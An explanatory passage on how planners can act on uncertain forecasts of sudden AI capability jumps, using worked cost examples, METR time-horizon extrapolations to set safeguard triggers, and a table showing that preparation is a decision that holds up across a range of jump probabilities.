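An indicator is useful to a planner only if it can change the decision. Suppose the chance of a jump is 4%, so the planner doesn't buy the safeguard, which costs 5, and has an expected loss of 4. An indicator has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the chance of a jump rises to 12%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 2%. Buying the safeguard only when the indicator appears reduces the average cost to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. The indicator is therefore worth 1.4, as long as it appears early enough for the safeguard to work. If it raised the chance only from 4% to 4.8%, it would be worth nothing, because the planner still wouldn't buy the safeguard.

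Month-long projects are a natural candidate, given the superforecasters' answers in the pilot. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that AI would be able to do them by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. By February 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.5 more doublings. That would happen around March 2028 if the time horizon doubled every seven months, or around April 2027 if it doubled every four months.

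A safeguard that takes 18 months to prepare and must be ready when AI reaches a month-long horizon would have to be started in September 2026 on the slower trend and in October 2025 on the faster one. A month-long horizon is therefore a poor trigger for starting such a slow safeguard. A horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, would come two doublings earlier and give 14 months of extra warning on the slower trend, but only 8 on the faster one. These dates are rough because METR's estimates of long horizons are very uncertain and its test tasks are tidier than open-ended research.

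Acting on earlier signs means more false alarms, so the response should also be less burdensome. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards.

### Plans that work at several speeds

A planner can also reduce the need for an accurate forecast. Suppose that spending 1 unit each year on preparation, such as drafting rules, hiring staff and testing equipment, lets a government respond quickly enough to avoid 70% of the loss from a jump. The average yearly costs are as follows.

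| Yearly chance of a jump | Do nothing | Prepare | Full safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 7 | 5 |

Preparation is the cheapest choice at both 2% and 10%, so the forecaster's error no longer affects the decision. At 20% the full safeguard is cheaper than preparation, but only by 2.

These results depend on how much preparation achieves. If it avoided only 20% of the loss, it would never be better than both of the other options. A planner can estimate the effect of preparation more directly than the chance of a jump, for example by running an exercise and timing the response. But some safeguards are slow to put in place however well a government prepares. A highly secure data centre can take years to build, and deciding to start still requires a forecast.
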